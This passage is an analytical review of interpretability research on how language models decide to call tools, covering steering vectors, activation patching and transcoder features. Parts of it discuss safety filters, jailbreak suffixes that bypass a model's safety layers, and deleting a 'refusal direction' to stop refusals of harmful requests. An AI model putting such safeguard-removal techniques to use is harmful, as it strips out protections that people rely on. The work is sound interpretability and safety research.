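This explanation doesn't work well for Hermes-3-8B. Its detection rate rises from 14.4% to 84.9%, while its MMLU-Pro score falls by only about one point. Mistral-22B also detects more with functions than with text, and loses less on MMLU-Pro. Writing the rules as functions seems useful in practice for these two models.

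The reason for the improvement is less clear. The model may recognise more requests as malicious, or it may recognise about the same number and report them as function calls, which are easier to detect than refusals in ordinary prose. When a test scores structured output, the result depends on both the judgement and the format. Llama-3.1-8B already has a detection rate of 74% with no rules, so Ji and colleagues must have counted some ordinary refusals as detections. They could still have counted a vague or partly compliant answer as a failure.

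One useful control would be a prompt that asks for the same verdict as JSON but defines no functions. If the model detected as many malicious requests with that prompt, the JSON format would explain the gain. Another would be to count every text reply that identifies the request as malicious, however the model words it. The reported results support trying functions for this kind of filter, but they are weaker evidence that function calling makes a model better at following instructions in general.

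### Skipping layers and blanking out clauses

To see what functions change inside the models, Ji and colleagues used a method similar to one from Zhao, Li and Sun (2023), in *Causality Analysis for Evaluating the Security of Large Language Models*. The method skips one layer at a time by passing the previous layer's output straight to the next, then compares the final logits with those of a normal run. For layer $l$, Ji and colleagues define the average causal effect as:

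$$\mathrm{ACE}_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\left\lVert M(i) - M'_l(i)\right\rVert_2$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts, $M(i)$ is the list of logits for prompt $i$ in a normal run, and $M'_l(i)$ is the list when the model skips layer $l$. A large value means the layer strongly influences the output.

Zhao and colleagues first used this approach to study safety training. In Llama-2-13B, one early layer had far more influence than the others when the prompt was openly harmful, but no layer stood out when the same kind of prompt ended in a string designed to defeat the model's safeguards. The researchers concluded that safety training had overfitted the model to plainly worded harmful requests, though they tested only 25 prompts of each kind. *SoK* (2025) later combined interventions on tokens, neurons, layers and internal representations in one framework.

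Skipping a layer is much less precise than the patching described earlier, because it removes the contributions of every attention head and the MLP block at every position. The squared distance also has no sign. Skipping a layer adds the same amount to it whether the call token's logit rises by 2 or falls by 2. The measure can therefore identify layers that matter for the output, but it cannot show whether they make a call more or less likely.

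Ji and colleagues compared how much rules given as text and rules given as functions changed the layers' effects, relative to a model with no rules. They scaled the effects to lie between 0 and 1 and summed the differences over all layers. The total was between 0.83 and 1.19 for text and between 1.59 and 2.18 for functions. They conclude that function calling substantially changes the model's internal logic.

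The choice of prompts suggests a simpler explanation. For each model, the researchers used 100 malicious requests that the model detected with functions and missed with text. They chose these requests to make the difference as clear as possible, but as a result the two conditions also led to different kinds of output. Producing a function call probably uses the layers differently from producing prose, regardless of whether the model has recognised the request as malicious. Including requests that the model detected in both conditions would help separate the effect of format from the effect of better judgement.

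In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues replaced one clause of the request at a time with hyphens and measured the change in the logits. They used whole clauses because a single token usually has a negligible effect. They then correlated each clause's influence with how close its meaning was to the request's real purpose. The correlation was 0.47 to 0.53 with no rules and 0.55 to 0.59 with the rules as functions. They take this as a sign that functions help the model ignore misleading text. But the comparison doesn't include the rules as ordinary text, so the modest increase could come from having the rules in any form.

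## A direction in the model's state that turns calls on and off

Rewording the request or deleting the format template can change whether a model calls a tool. Gong and colleagues changed the decision without changing the prompt, by adding one fixed vector, which they named the *tool-call vector*, to the residual stream of Qwen3-8B at one layer and one position. The model then called a tool for requests it would otherwise have answered with text. Subtracting the vector stopped calls.

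Patching needs a matching prompt for every request because it copies a whole state from one run into another. The tool-call vector is the same for all requests, so a researcher can test it on prompts without a match. If it works on those prompts too, the model probably uses something like this direction for call decisions in general, not only to tell "save" from "explore".

### Computing the vector

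The vector comes from 300 of the 500 contrastive pairs, and the other 200 serve as the test. For each pair, the researchers ran the execution request $x_i^{\text{ex}}$ and the analysis request $x_i^{\text{an}}$ and recorded the residual stream at the prediction position $p$ as it entered layer 24. They chose this place because patching there had produced a call on every held-out analysis request. They then took the difference within each pair and averaged the differences:

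$$\Delta_i = h_p^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{ex}}) - h_p^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{an}}) \qquad\qquad \mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\Delta_i$$

Subtracting within a pair removes most of what the two prompts share, such as the programming task and the tool schema. Averaging over pairs then shrinks differences specific to one task or one combination of verbs. The resulting vector, $\mu_\Delta$, contains everything that regularly differs between the two kinds of request at that point in the model.

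The 200 test pairs differ in wording and task source from the 300 pairs used to fit the vector. The verb "inspect" appears in 40 of the test pairs and in none of the fitting pairs. Most fitting pairs (188) use tasks from APPS, a collection of programming problems, while most test pairs (135) use tasks from another collection, CodeContests. These small differences make it less likely that the vector only fits particular wordings or tasks.

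### Scoring the effect

Gong and colleagues measured how far the vector moves the call token's logit, as a fraction of the original gap between execution and analysis requests. With $\bar z$ for the mean logit of the call token on the test pairs, the two scores are:

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \frac{\bar z^{\,\text{an}+\mu} - \bar z^{\,\text{an}}}{\bar z^{\,\text{ex}} - \bar z^{\,\text{an}}} \qquad\qquad \text{Necessity} = \frac{\bar z^{\,\text{ex}} - \bar z^{\,\text{ex}-\mu}}{\bar z^{\,\text{ex}} - \bar z^{\,\text{an}}}$$

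The superscript $\text{an}+\mu$ stands for analysis requests with the vector added, and $\text{ex}-\mu$ for execution requests with the vector subtracted. In Qwen3-8B, the numbers are:

| Requests | Mean logit of the call token | Call rate |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 25.11 | 0% |
| Analysis, vector added | 32.50 | 100% |
| Execution | 32.28 | 100% |
| Execution, vector subtracted | 24.80 | 0% |

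The call token's average logit is 32.28 on execution requests and 25.11 on analysis requests, a gap of 7.17. Adding the vector on analysis requests raises the logit to 32.50, an increase of 7.39, so sufficiency is 7.39 / 7.17 ≈ 1.03. Subtracting it on execution requests lowers the logit to 24.80, a decrease of 7.48, so necessity is 7.48 / 7.17 ≈ 1.04. Both scores are slightly above 1 because the vector changes the logit by slightly more than the original gap.

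A score of 1 doesn't guarantee a call, so the call rates matter as well. We should expect these scores if almost the whole difference between the two requests passes through this one position and the later layers respond to it roughly linearly, because adding the average difference would then close roughly the average gap. The scores add to the patching result by showing that this simple picture holds. One averaged vector replaces 200 individual states and still changes the decision on every test pair.

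### The neighbouring layers

Gong and colleagues checked how much the results depend on the choice of layer 24 by computing a separate vector at each of four layers, using 200 pairs from another set of prompts. They tested each vector on 300 further pairs and compared it with a random vector of the same length. The table gives the call rate after each intervention.

| Intervention | Layer 22 | Layer 23 | Layer 24 | Layer 25 |
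|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis request, fitted vector added | 82.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Analysis request, random vector added | 0.0% | 0.3% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| Execution request, fitted vector subtracted | 45.7% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Execution request, random vector subtracted | 100.0% | 99.7% | 97.7% | 100.0% |

Turning calls on works one layer earlier than turning them off. At layer 23, adding the vector produces a call on every analysis request, but subtracting it still leaves calls on 12% of execution requests. This is probably because layer 23 itself adds much of the difference between the two kinds of request, so a vector measured before that layer doesn't include that part.

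Layer 24 is the earliest of the four layers with complete control in both directions. Layer 25 does equally well, and random vectors have less effect there. The 18.7% for a random vector at layer 24 may be due to one unlucky draw, since random vectors do almost nothing at the tested layers on either side. Averaging over many random vectors would show whether layer 24 is easier to disturb. Either way, layer 24 is a convenient place to intervene and has no special status as the point of decision.

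Where and how a researcher removes the direction also matters. In another test, Gong and colleagues used a method from research on why chat models refuse harmful requests. At every position and every layer, they deleted the part of the residual stream that lies along the tool-call direction:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h\cdot\hat\mu_\Delta)\,\hat\mu_\Delta$$

Here $\hat\mu_\Delta$ is the vector scaled to length 1. This intervention is far larger than a single subtraction at one position, but it stopped only about 60% of calls, while the single subtraction stopped them all. The researchers conclude that the state at layer 24 matters more than the direction itself.

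Another possible explanation is that deleting the component sets the coordinate along the direction to zero, which may not be the value that goes with a text reply. Execution and analysis requests lie about 60 units apart along this direction at layer 24. If execution requests were at +30 and analysis requests at −30, subtracting the vector would move an execution request to −30, while deletion would move it only to 0. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), which extracts a call direction by a different method, reports that fixing the coordinate at a chosen value affects the decision but gives less control than adding the vector.

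### Other tools and other verbs

All the results so far come from coding requests with `write_file` as the only tool. Gong and colleagues next applied the same direction to requests for web searches, SQL database queries and emails. They kept the general form of the scaffold but changed the tool schema, the task and the verbs. The call-side verbs, such as "retrieve", "execute" and "dispatch", don't occur in the coding pairs. Each domain had 100 test pairs, and the two requests in a pair again differed only in the opening word.

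| Tool | Calls induced by adding | Logit shift from adding | Calls suppressed by subtracting | Logit shift from subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `web_search` | 100% | 0.93 | 100% | 0.75 |
| `run_sql` | 100% | 0.79 | 100% | 0.77 |
| `send_email` | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 1.30 |

The logit shifts are fractions of the original gap in each domain, like the sufficiency and necessity scores. A random vector of the same length changed no decisions. These results are good evidence that the direction is not specific to writing files or to the verbs associated with that task.

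However, this tests only the direction, because the researchers adjusted the vector's length for each domain. They used separate training pairs from that domain to measure how far apart call and text prompts lie, and scaled the vector to match. Some adjustment is reasonable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the length of an average difference varies between datasets even when the individual differences are about equally long, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Two differences of length 10 average to a vector of length 10 if they point the same way, but 7.1 if they are at right angles. A developer reusing the vector this way for a new tool would still need some example pairs for that tool.

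### Long conversations

A harder test uses τ²-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service conversations using tools. Gong and colleagues took conversations from its telecoms domain without rewriting the requests to contain a particular verb. They stopped each conversation at a point where Qwen3-8B was about to reply, then added or subtracted the original vector without adjusting its length. The prompts were between 5,385 and 15,690 tokens long, offered 16 to 43 tools, and contained the earlier turns and tool calls.

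Subtracting the vector suppressed 73 of 199 calls (36.7%). Adding it turned 140 of 200 text replies (70.0%) into calls. Random vectors of the same length changed 1.5% of the calls and none of the text replies.

The direction clearly affects calls in these conversations, but it controls them much less than on the coding pairs. After the subtraction, Qwen3-8B still makes nearly two thirds of its calls. The call token's logit falls by 5.55 on average, somewhat less than the 7.48 on the coding requests. Calls may also start with a larger lead over text, since a conversation full of earlier calls makes another more likely. Adding the vector raises the logit by 19.42, more than two and a half times the rise on coding requests, yet 30% of the replies remain text. The later layers therefore respond differently to the same vector in different settings, so its effect in one doesn't reliably predict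 its effect in another.

These figures measure control over the first token and are only weak evidence of whether the agent does its job better. On many turns text is presumably the right reply, such as when the agent has to ask the customer something, and forcing a call there would be a mistake.

### Requests without an action verb

People often imply that they want an assistant to do something without telling it to. Gong and colleagues wrote 600 such requests about code, fact-checking, databases and online services. Some are questions that begin "Is it true that", and others are remarks such as "I haven't gotten to [a task] yet". For each combination of topic and phrasing, the researchers took up to ten requests that led to a tool call, which gave 160 requests for Qwen3-8B.

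Subtracting the vector at its original length suppressed 93.1% of these calls. Subtracting it at 1.5 times that length suppressed all of them, while a random vector of the same length suppressed 16.2%. The vector came from pairs that differ only in their verb, but if it encoded only whether the user wrote an action verb, subtracting it should have had little effect on requests without one.

The researchers tested only suppression here, so it remains open whether adding the vector would induce calls on verb-free requests that the model normally answers with text. They also caution that the result concerns the state just before the decision, so explicit and implicit requests could reach that state through quite different computations.

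### Seven models

Gong and colleagues repeated the procedure on six other open-weight models and computed a separate vector for each. The column for new domains averages induced and suppressed calls over the different domains, with the length adjusted as before. The last two columns give τ²-Bench results at the original length.

| Model | Sufficiency | Necessity | New domains | Conversations: calls suppressed | Conversations: calls induced |
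|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.71 | 87.7% | 61.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 1.04 | 100.0% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.97 | 0.84 | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 91.1% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 100.0% | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.90 | 0.76 | 100.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 43.0% | 95.5% | 45.0% |

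In the conversations, random vectors induced no calls in any model. They suppressed at most 8% of calls in six of the models and 17.3% in Qwen3.5-9B. All seven models, which come from three developers, therefore have a vector that can shift the decision toward or away from calling a tool.

How well the vector suppresses calls in conversations varies a great deal between models, and the scores on the paired prompts don't predict it. Qwen3-8B has the highest necessity score, 1.04, but the lowest suppression rate in conversations. Qwen3.5-4B has the lowest necessity score, 0.61, but loses 88.4% of its calls. Anyone using such a vector in an agent would have to test it on that agent's own conversations.

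Qwen3.5-4B is also the model in which adding the vector nearly fails, turning only 7.5% of text replies into calls. The researchers summarise the two conversation columns by their average, 47.9%, which hides this. The vector did poorly even though the researchers tested it on telecoms conversations and had computed it from telecoms conversations in τ²-Bench, with a changed verb in the request. Mistral's vector also comes from telecoms conversations, but the researchers tested it in the benchmark's retail domain, where it worked well for turning calls both on and off. Since neither vector comes from coding tasks, the conversation results for these two models don't show transfer from coding to customer service.

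Granite is the weakest case overall. Its vector controls only 43.0% of decisions in the new domains, even with the length adjusted, and induces calls on fewer than half of the text turns. It does suppress 95.5% of calls in conversations. On verb-free requests, it is again the exception. The table starts with the model whose calls a random vector stops most often:

| Model | Requests tested | Calls suppressed, original length | 1.5 times the length | Random vector, 1.5 times the length |
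|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 187 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 161 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 117 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 186 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 33.9% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 200 | 35.5% | 88.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 160 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 16.2% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 147 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 5.4% |

The last column matters as much as the others. In Qwen3.5-9B, less than half of the effect at 1.5 times the vector's original length, about 26 percentage points, depends on the vector's direction. The fitted vector also stops every call at its original length, where direction may matter more, but the researchers give no random control for verb-free requests at that length. The Mistral result is more convincing because a random vector stops only 5.4% of the calls.

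Gong and colleagues report no confidence intervals for any of these figures. With 199 calls, sampling error alone gives the 36.7% for Qwen3-8B a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, and the true margin is larger if several decision points come from the same conversation. Sampling error can't explain the big differences between models, but it could explain a difference as small as 69.0% against 73.0%.

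### Pairs chosen because the verb flips them

The researchers kept only pairs in which the verb flips the decision. The call rates of 100% and 0% before any intervention therefore result from this selection, and the 100% recovery applies only to such pairs. The researchers also chose the verbs separately for each model.

Suppose swapping the verb turned a call into text on 700 of 1,000 candidate pairs, and on the other 300 both requests led to the same kind of reply. Copying the state from the execution request could then turn text into a call on at most 700 pairs, but the recovery rate would still be 100% because the researchers discarded the other 300. The rate shows whether the state at layer 24 carries the decision when the verb changes it. The selection is sensible for that purpose, because a pair in which both requests lead to text has no call to transfer.

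In Qwen3-8B, the selection may have removed few candidate pairs. On one set of 300 candidate pairs, the model opened a call on only 3.6% of analysis requests, and on a separate set of 300 coding tasks it opened one on every execution request. So for short coding prompts with this scaffold, the verb seems to almost always determine whether the model opens a call. We can infer little from this about the other models, or about prompts where what the user wants is less clear.

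The conversations and the verb-free requests are a better guide to how reliably the vector controls calls outside the laboratory pairs, because the researchers sorted them only by what the model did before the intervention and didn't require a partner prompt that gave the opposite result. On these, Qwen3-8B's rates are 36.7%, 70.0% and 93.1%. The absence of paired selection can't fully explain the lower figures, since the conversations are also far longer and contain many more tools.

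### Whether the vector only pushes the call token

A more serious objection is that adding the vector near the last layer would produce calls even if the model had made its decision much earlier and in a completely different form. Apart from a rescaling, the call token's logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a fixed vector of output weights, $w_{\text{call}}$. Adding any vector that points along $w_{\text{call}}$ just before the end therefore raises this logit, whatever the prompt contains. Near the last layer, the average difference between prompts that lead to a call and prompts that lead to text is bound to include such a component, because the model is by then about to output one token or the other.

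The objection is strongest for the two Qwen3.5 models, which each have only one layer left to run after the intervention, and weakest for Mistral and Qwen3-8B, which have 15 and 12 layers left.

For Qwen3-8B, there is direct evidence against the objection. Gong and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into logits as if that layer were the last. At the end of the model, the call token's logit differs by about 7.1 between execution and analysis requests. Under the logit lens, this gap reaches a tenth of that value only after layer 25, and a quarter only after layer 29. The vector enters at layer 24, where the difference it reproduces between the two kinds of request barely favours the call token. The later layers turn that difference into a preference for calling, through attention heads and MLP blocks that the next section describes.

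Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same objection more fully for the choice among tools in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*. They computed average differences in the model's state between requests for different tools and used them to switch the model from one tool to another. At each layer, they compared this difference vector with a direction built only from the output weights of the tools' names. Near the last layer, the output-weight direction switched at least as many calls as the difference vector. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, the difference vector switched more, and removing the part of it that pointed along the output weights left most of the effect. The abstract of an earlier version had located the effect almost entirely in the output weights for the target's first token, but the layer-by-layer comparison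 limits that conclusion to the end of the network.

At middle depth, the same procedure can thus produce a vector that later layers interpret, while near the end it can produce one that mostly shifts a single token's score. Wu and colleagues studied which tool the model names, so their result doesn't directly show how the vector affects the call decision, but it is a good reason to read the Qwen3.5 results cautiously. The vector's perfect transfer to new domains and to verb-free requests in Qwen3.5-9B could reflect a general internal state behind the call decision, but a vector that simply raised the call token's logit would transfer in much the same way. The low induction rate in Qwen3.5-4B is also compatible with this second explanation, since a limited increase in the call token's logit fails wherever a text token's logit is far enough ahead. Comparing the fitted vector with $w_{\text{call}}$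 itself, at the same layer and length, would distinguish the two explanations.

The distinction matters less for someone who only wants to switch calls on or off, because once the call token is in the output, it becomes part of the model's input and the model is likely to continue with a call. Wu and colleagues point out that steering after the last layer changes only the scores for the first output token, so the model would then generate the tool's name and arguments from the unaltered prompt.

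## How the model holds back a default tendency to call

The tool-call vector is a difference between two averages, so it can't show which kind of request creates the difference. Execution requests might push the model towards a call, analysis requests might push it away from one, or both. With the usual scaffold, Qwen3-8B opens a call on 87% of neutral coding requests. Gong and colleagues argue that calling is the default and that analysis requests suppress it. To test this, they measured what each component adds in the layers where the difference builds up.

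### Where the difference builds up

At each layer, they measured how far apart the two kinds of request lie along the tool-call direction:

$$g_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_p^{(l)}(x_i^{\text{ex}}) - h_p^{(l)}(x_i^{\text{an}})\right)\cdot\hat\mu_\Delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $\hat\mu_\Delta$ is the layer 24 vector scaled to length 1. The gap $g_l$ stays near zero for the first fifteen layers, grows modestly in the middle layers and rises steeply in layers 20 to 23. It is about 60 when the residual stream enters layer 24.

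The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each component's direct contribution to the rise can be measured by projecting its output onto the same direction. In layers 20 to 23, MLP blocks supply 77.7% of this contribution and attention heads 22.3%. The MLP block in layer 23 alone adds 22.5, more than a third of the final gap.

These shares understate the role of attention. The MLP blocks turn most of the information into the form that later controls the call, but they can only work on what attention heads have already brought to the prediction position.

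MLP blocks also contribute more than attention heads in the four other models for which Gong and colleagues give a ratio, from about 2:1 in Qwen3-4B to 7.5:1 in Granite.

### Splitting an MLP block into features

The output of an MLP block is one long vector, and many of the block's internal units contribute to it at once. To see which parts respond to which requests, the researchers used *transcoders*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe a transcoder as a wider network that imitates an MLP block but has only a few units active at a time. Each unit, or *feature*, adds a fixed vector to the output, multiplied by how active the feature is:

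$$\text{MLP}^{(l)}(x) \approx b^{(l)} + \sum_f a_{lf}(x)\,w_f^{(l)}$$

The activation $a_{lf}(x)$ is never negative, $w_f^{(l)}$ is the feature's output direction, and $b^{(l)}$ is a constant that cancels when one compares two prompts. The transcoders for layers 20 to 23 have 655,360 features in total.

Gong and colleagues give each feature a signed score for its contribution to the gap:

$$\kappa_{lf} = \left(\bar a_{lf}^{\,\text{ex}} - \bar a_{lf}^{\,\text{an}}\right)\left(w_f^{(l)}\cdot\hat\mu_\Delta\right)$$

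The first factor is the feature's average activation on execution requests minus its average activation on analysis requests. The second is positive if the feature's output points towards a call and negative if it points away. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 on analysis requests and 0 on execution requests, and its output direction has a projection of −3, its score is (0 − 2) × (−3) = 6. This feature widens the gap between the two kinds of request by pushing away from a call on analysis requests, and it has no effect on execution requests. A feature that is active only on execution requests and points towards a call also gets a positive score, so telling suppression from promotion requires looking at the two factors separately.

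The researchers therefore added up the absolute values of the scores for features more active on analysis requests and for features more active on execution requests.

| Layer | Total for features more active on analysis requests | Total for features more active on execution requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 0.26 |
| 21 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.34 |
| 22 | 1.85 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| 23 | 5.98 | 1.43 | 4.18 |
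| All four | 9.54 | 4.79 | 1.99 |

Most of the imbalance comes from layer 23. The difference between the totals is 4.75. It equals the net contribution of features that point away from a call minus that of features that point towards one, so suppression contributes more to the gap than promotion does. The ratio of the totals is 1.99, but this doesn't mean there is twice as much suppression as promotion, because the totals mix features that widen the gap with features that narrow it. The analysis side also has the larger total in the other six models, with ratios from 1.30 in Qwen3.5-9B to 3.26 in Qwen3-4B.

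To find out what the features respond to, Gong and colleagues examined the 640 with the most extreme scores and sorted 426 of them into families, based on the tokens each feature promotes and the requests that activate it most. The family with the largest total contribution has 115 features and seems to concern analysis and things that need no action. One of these features, in layer 23, promotes words such as "nowhere", "none", "neither" and "nothing", and the training requests that activate it most begin with "Discuss" and "Explore". A second family, for execution requests, has 292 features, but their average contribution is about a quarter as large.

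In the first family, 102 of the 115 features are more active on analysis requests and point away from a call. This is weaker support for the suppression account than it appears, because the sorting rules depended on when a feature is active and which way it points.

The transcoders also seem to miss much of what the blocks do. In layer 23, the absolute values of all the feature scores sum to 7.41, while the block itself adds 22.5 to the gap. If both figures are in the same units, as their definitions suggest, the features explain at most a third of that block's contribution. The balance between suppression and promotion in the rest is unknown.

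The feature comparison also lacks neutral requests. If execution requests had no effect on the default tendency, the features should behave much the same on a neutral request like "Consider the function body" as on "Write the function body". Execution-side features account for a third of the combined total, so execution requests probably affect the tendency too. The scores are consistent with analysis requests affecting it more.

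### Switching off five features

If these features suppress tool calls, removing them should lead to more calls. Gong and colleagues chose the five features with the largest suppressive scores on the training pairs and set their contributions at the prediction position to zero. They did this on 200 analysis requests, six of which led to a call without the intervention.

| Features set to zero | Shift towards a call at layer 24 | Share of the gap closed | Call rate |
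|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| Five suppressive features | 5.30 | 8.82% | 25.5% |
| Five random features from the same layers | 0.14 | 0.23% | 2.5% |

When the researchers removed something the model had computed itself, 45 of the 200 requests switched from text to a call. This is the most direct evidence for suppression, because the requests still asked for a discussion and the researchers added nothing from an execution run.

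The random control is weak, however. Few transcoder features are active on any given prompt, so five random ones usually contribute almost nothing, and the tiny shift of 0.14 suggests that this happened here. A better control would remove five features that are just as active on analysis requests but point in a different direction. That would show whether the calls return because of the features' direction or because the researchers removed a large part of the block's output.

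About three quarters of the requests still lead to text. Five features out of hundreds of thousands could hardly account for all the suppression, and the researchers don't report the effect of removing more. But a shift of less than a tenth of the gap changes more than a fifth of the decisions, so many analysis requests must be quite close to the point at which the model opens a call.

### Swapping the MLP outputs

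In a second experiment, Gong and colleagues swapped the complete outputs of all four MLP blocks at the prediction position between each execution request and its paired analysis request. They then restored parts of the original state at layer 24 to see which part the decision depended on. The table shows positions along the tool-call direction, where unmodified analysis requests average 0 and unmodified execution requests average 60.1.

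| Request | Intervention | Position | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | None | 60.1 | 100.0% |
| Execution | MLP outputs from analysis | 15.8 | 93.0% |
| Execution | Same, then original position restored | 60.1 | 100.0% |
| Execution | Same, then everything but the position restored | 15.8 | 58.0% |
| Analysis | None | 0 | 3.0% |
| Analysis | MLP outputs from execution | 45.0 | 95.0% |
| Analysis | Same, then original position restored | 0 | 0.0% |
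| Analysis | Same, then everything but the position restored | 45.0 | 99.5% |

In the analysis half, swapping the MLP outputs raises the call rate from 3% to 95%. Restoring only the position along the call direction brings the rate down to zero, while restoring everything else doesn't lower it at all. So the MLP blocks affect the call through this one coordinate. The execution half supports the same conclusion less strongly, because the swap stopped only 7% of calls, which left little for the restoration to reverse.

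The swaps move the two kinds of request almost equally far, by about 44 and 45 units, but nearly all analysis requests switch to calls, while nearly all execution requests stay calls. Their positions on the scale explain most of this difference. At 15.8, an execution request has lost three quarters of its lead and still opens a call. Removing five features moved analysis requests only to 5.3, yet that was enough to produce some calls. The model therefore seems to switch near the analysis end of the scale, so execution requests can move far toward that end and still produce calls.

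This fits the idea that the model tends to call by default and has to suppress that tendency, because the call returns without the analysis-side outputs. But the researchers replaced those outputs with ones from execution requests, which may promote a call in addition to lacking the suppression. Using outputs from a neutral request instead would test the default more directly.

The 93% fits this account less well. If the MLP blocks in these layers did all the suppressing, inserting their analysis-side outputs into an execution request should have stopped the call. It didn't, so those outputs are necessary for a text reply but not sufficient. The remaining 15.8 units come from the components that the swap didn't change, which are the attention heads in the same layers and everything before layer 20. The model writes text only when both the MLP outputs and the rest of the state come from an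 analysis request. If either comes from an execution request, it still calls the tool.

The suppression account does not explain one further result. At position 15.8, the model opens a call for execution requests 93% of the time if the rest of the state includes the analysis-side outputs, but only 58% of the time if it is the original execution state. The other comparisons at equal positions show smaller differences in the same direction, 99.5% against 95.0% at position 45 and 3.0% against 0.0% at position 0. Apart from their effect along the call direction, the analysis-side outputs apparently make calls more likely, sometimes only slightly. Perhaps another part of the MLP output partly offsets the suppression, or the later layers respond oddly to a combination of values that no real prompt produces.

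### A comparison with refusal

Gong and colleagues compare their account with earlier work on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, including one for the health benefits of yoga. Removing it everywhere in the model largely stopped refusals of harmful requests.

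In this comparison, answering the user corresponds to calling the tool, and refusing corresponds to writing text. In both cases, a signal can override the model's usual response, and a single average difference can switch the behaviour. The refusal direction therefore corresponds to the tool-call vector with its sign reversed.

The mechanisms are less closely parallel. Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction controls refusal, but it could do so without a default that features push against. Deleting the tool-call direction throughout the model, as they did with the refusal direction, stopped only about 60% of calls. The two tests aren't equivalent, though, because deleting the refusal direction removes the override. An equivalent test would delete the tool-call direction on analysis requests and count how many calls return.

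*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and found that the directions differ. The directions for safety refusals are closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Steering with any of the directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses, and the choice of direction mainly affects how it words the refusal. Similarly, one direction could control whether a model calls a tool without being the only way the model represents that decision. The pairs with "write" and "discuss" cover just one reason not to call a tool. When a tool or a detail in the request is missing, a different direction might produce the text reply.

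### From the call state to the call token

The call state at layer 24 barely favours the call token, so layers 24 to 35 have to turn that state into the model's first word. Gong and colleagues traced this process through the attention heads and MLP blocks of layers 25 to 35.

On execution requests, three attention heads (head 9 in layer 29 and heads 11 and 29 in layer 33) attend more to the format template and less to the role instructions. In one of them, the share of attention on the template rises by an average of 72.6 percentage points, even though the scaffold is the same in both prompts. The table gives each head's direct contribution to the call token's logit.

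| Head | Execution | Analysis | Analysis, vector added at layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 29, head 9 | 6.99 | 1.43 | 6.91 |
| Layer 33, head 11 | 5.60 | 1.46 | 5.30 |
| Layer 33, head 29 | 24.58 | 11.13 | 24.43 |

Adding the vector to an analysis request brought all three heads almost exactly to the values they have on execution requests. The prompt's wording was the same, so the heads must be responding to the internal state. Subtracting the vector from execution requests reduced the total direct support for the call token in layers 30 to 35 by about 35%.

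The state at layer 24 plausibly determines whether these heads retrieve the call format from the template. The figures show that the state changes what the heads contribute, but they don't show that the contribution comes from the template. Blocking only the heads' attention to the template would test whether it does.

Among the MLP blocks, the one in layer 34 has the largest effect. Replacing its output on analysis requests with the execution-side output raised the call rate from 3.6% to 53.3%. The same replacement raised the rate to 52.3% in layer 27 and 44.8% in layer 25, so the effect is spread over early and late stages.

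Much of the layer 34 effect comes from a single transcoder feature, 109925. It is most active at the boundaries of tool schemas, and its output raises the call token's logit. Its average activation is 124.43 on execution requests, 67.63 on analysis requests and 126.00 on analysis requests with the vector added. Setting this feature alone to its activation on execution requests produced calls on 37.0% of 200 analysis requests. On the same requests, replacing the whole block's output produced calls on 41.0%, and replacing an unrelated feature produced calls on 6.5%.

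This feature is more than half as active on analysis requests as on execution requests, so it isn't simply on for one and off for the other. It seems to support opening a call whenever the prompt contains tool schemas, with a strength that depends on the request. Restoring it directly raises the call token's logit by about 2.8, with only one layer left before the output. Any change of that size so late in the model would probably produce some calls. The feature is one route by which the model ordinarily raises this logit, but restoring it leaves most decisions unchanged.

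The evidence that a call state comes before the readout is also strongest for Qwen3-8B. In that model, the logit lens first shows a gap of more than 1 in the call token's logit at layer 27, after the intervention at layer 24. In Granite, the gap appears at layer 16, before the intervention at layer 35. It also appears before the intervention layer in Mistral, Qwen3-14B and both Qwen3.5 models. These five models already show some preference for the call token by the intervention layer, so the vector may partly copy a readout that has begun.

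### Why direct attribution and patching disagree

The three heads contribute a lot to the call token's logit, but patching them one at a time changes relatively few decisions. Patching some other heads changes many decisions, even though those heads contribute almost nothing to the logit directly. The table shows both measures for six heads on a larger set of prompts, where the call rate was 3.6% before patching. The fourth column is the difference between the second and third.

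| Head | Difference in direct contribution | Change in logit after patching | Change through later components | Call rate after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 25, head 6 | 0.06 | 1.28 | +1.22 | 40.4% |
| Layer 28, head 3 | 0.26 | 1.38 | +1.12 | 36.1% |
| Layer 26, head 14 | 0.04 | 0.91 | +0.87 | 24.3% |
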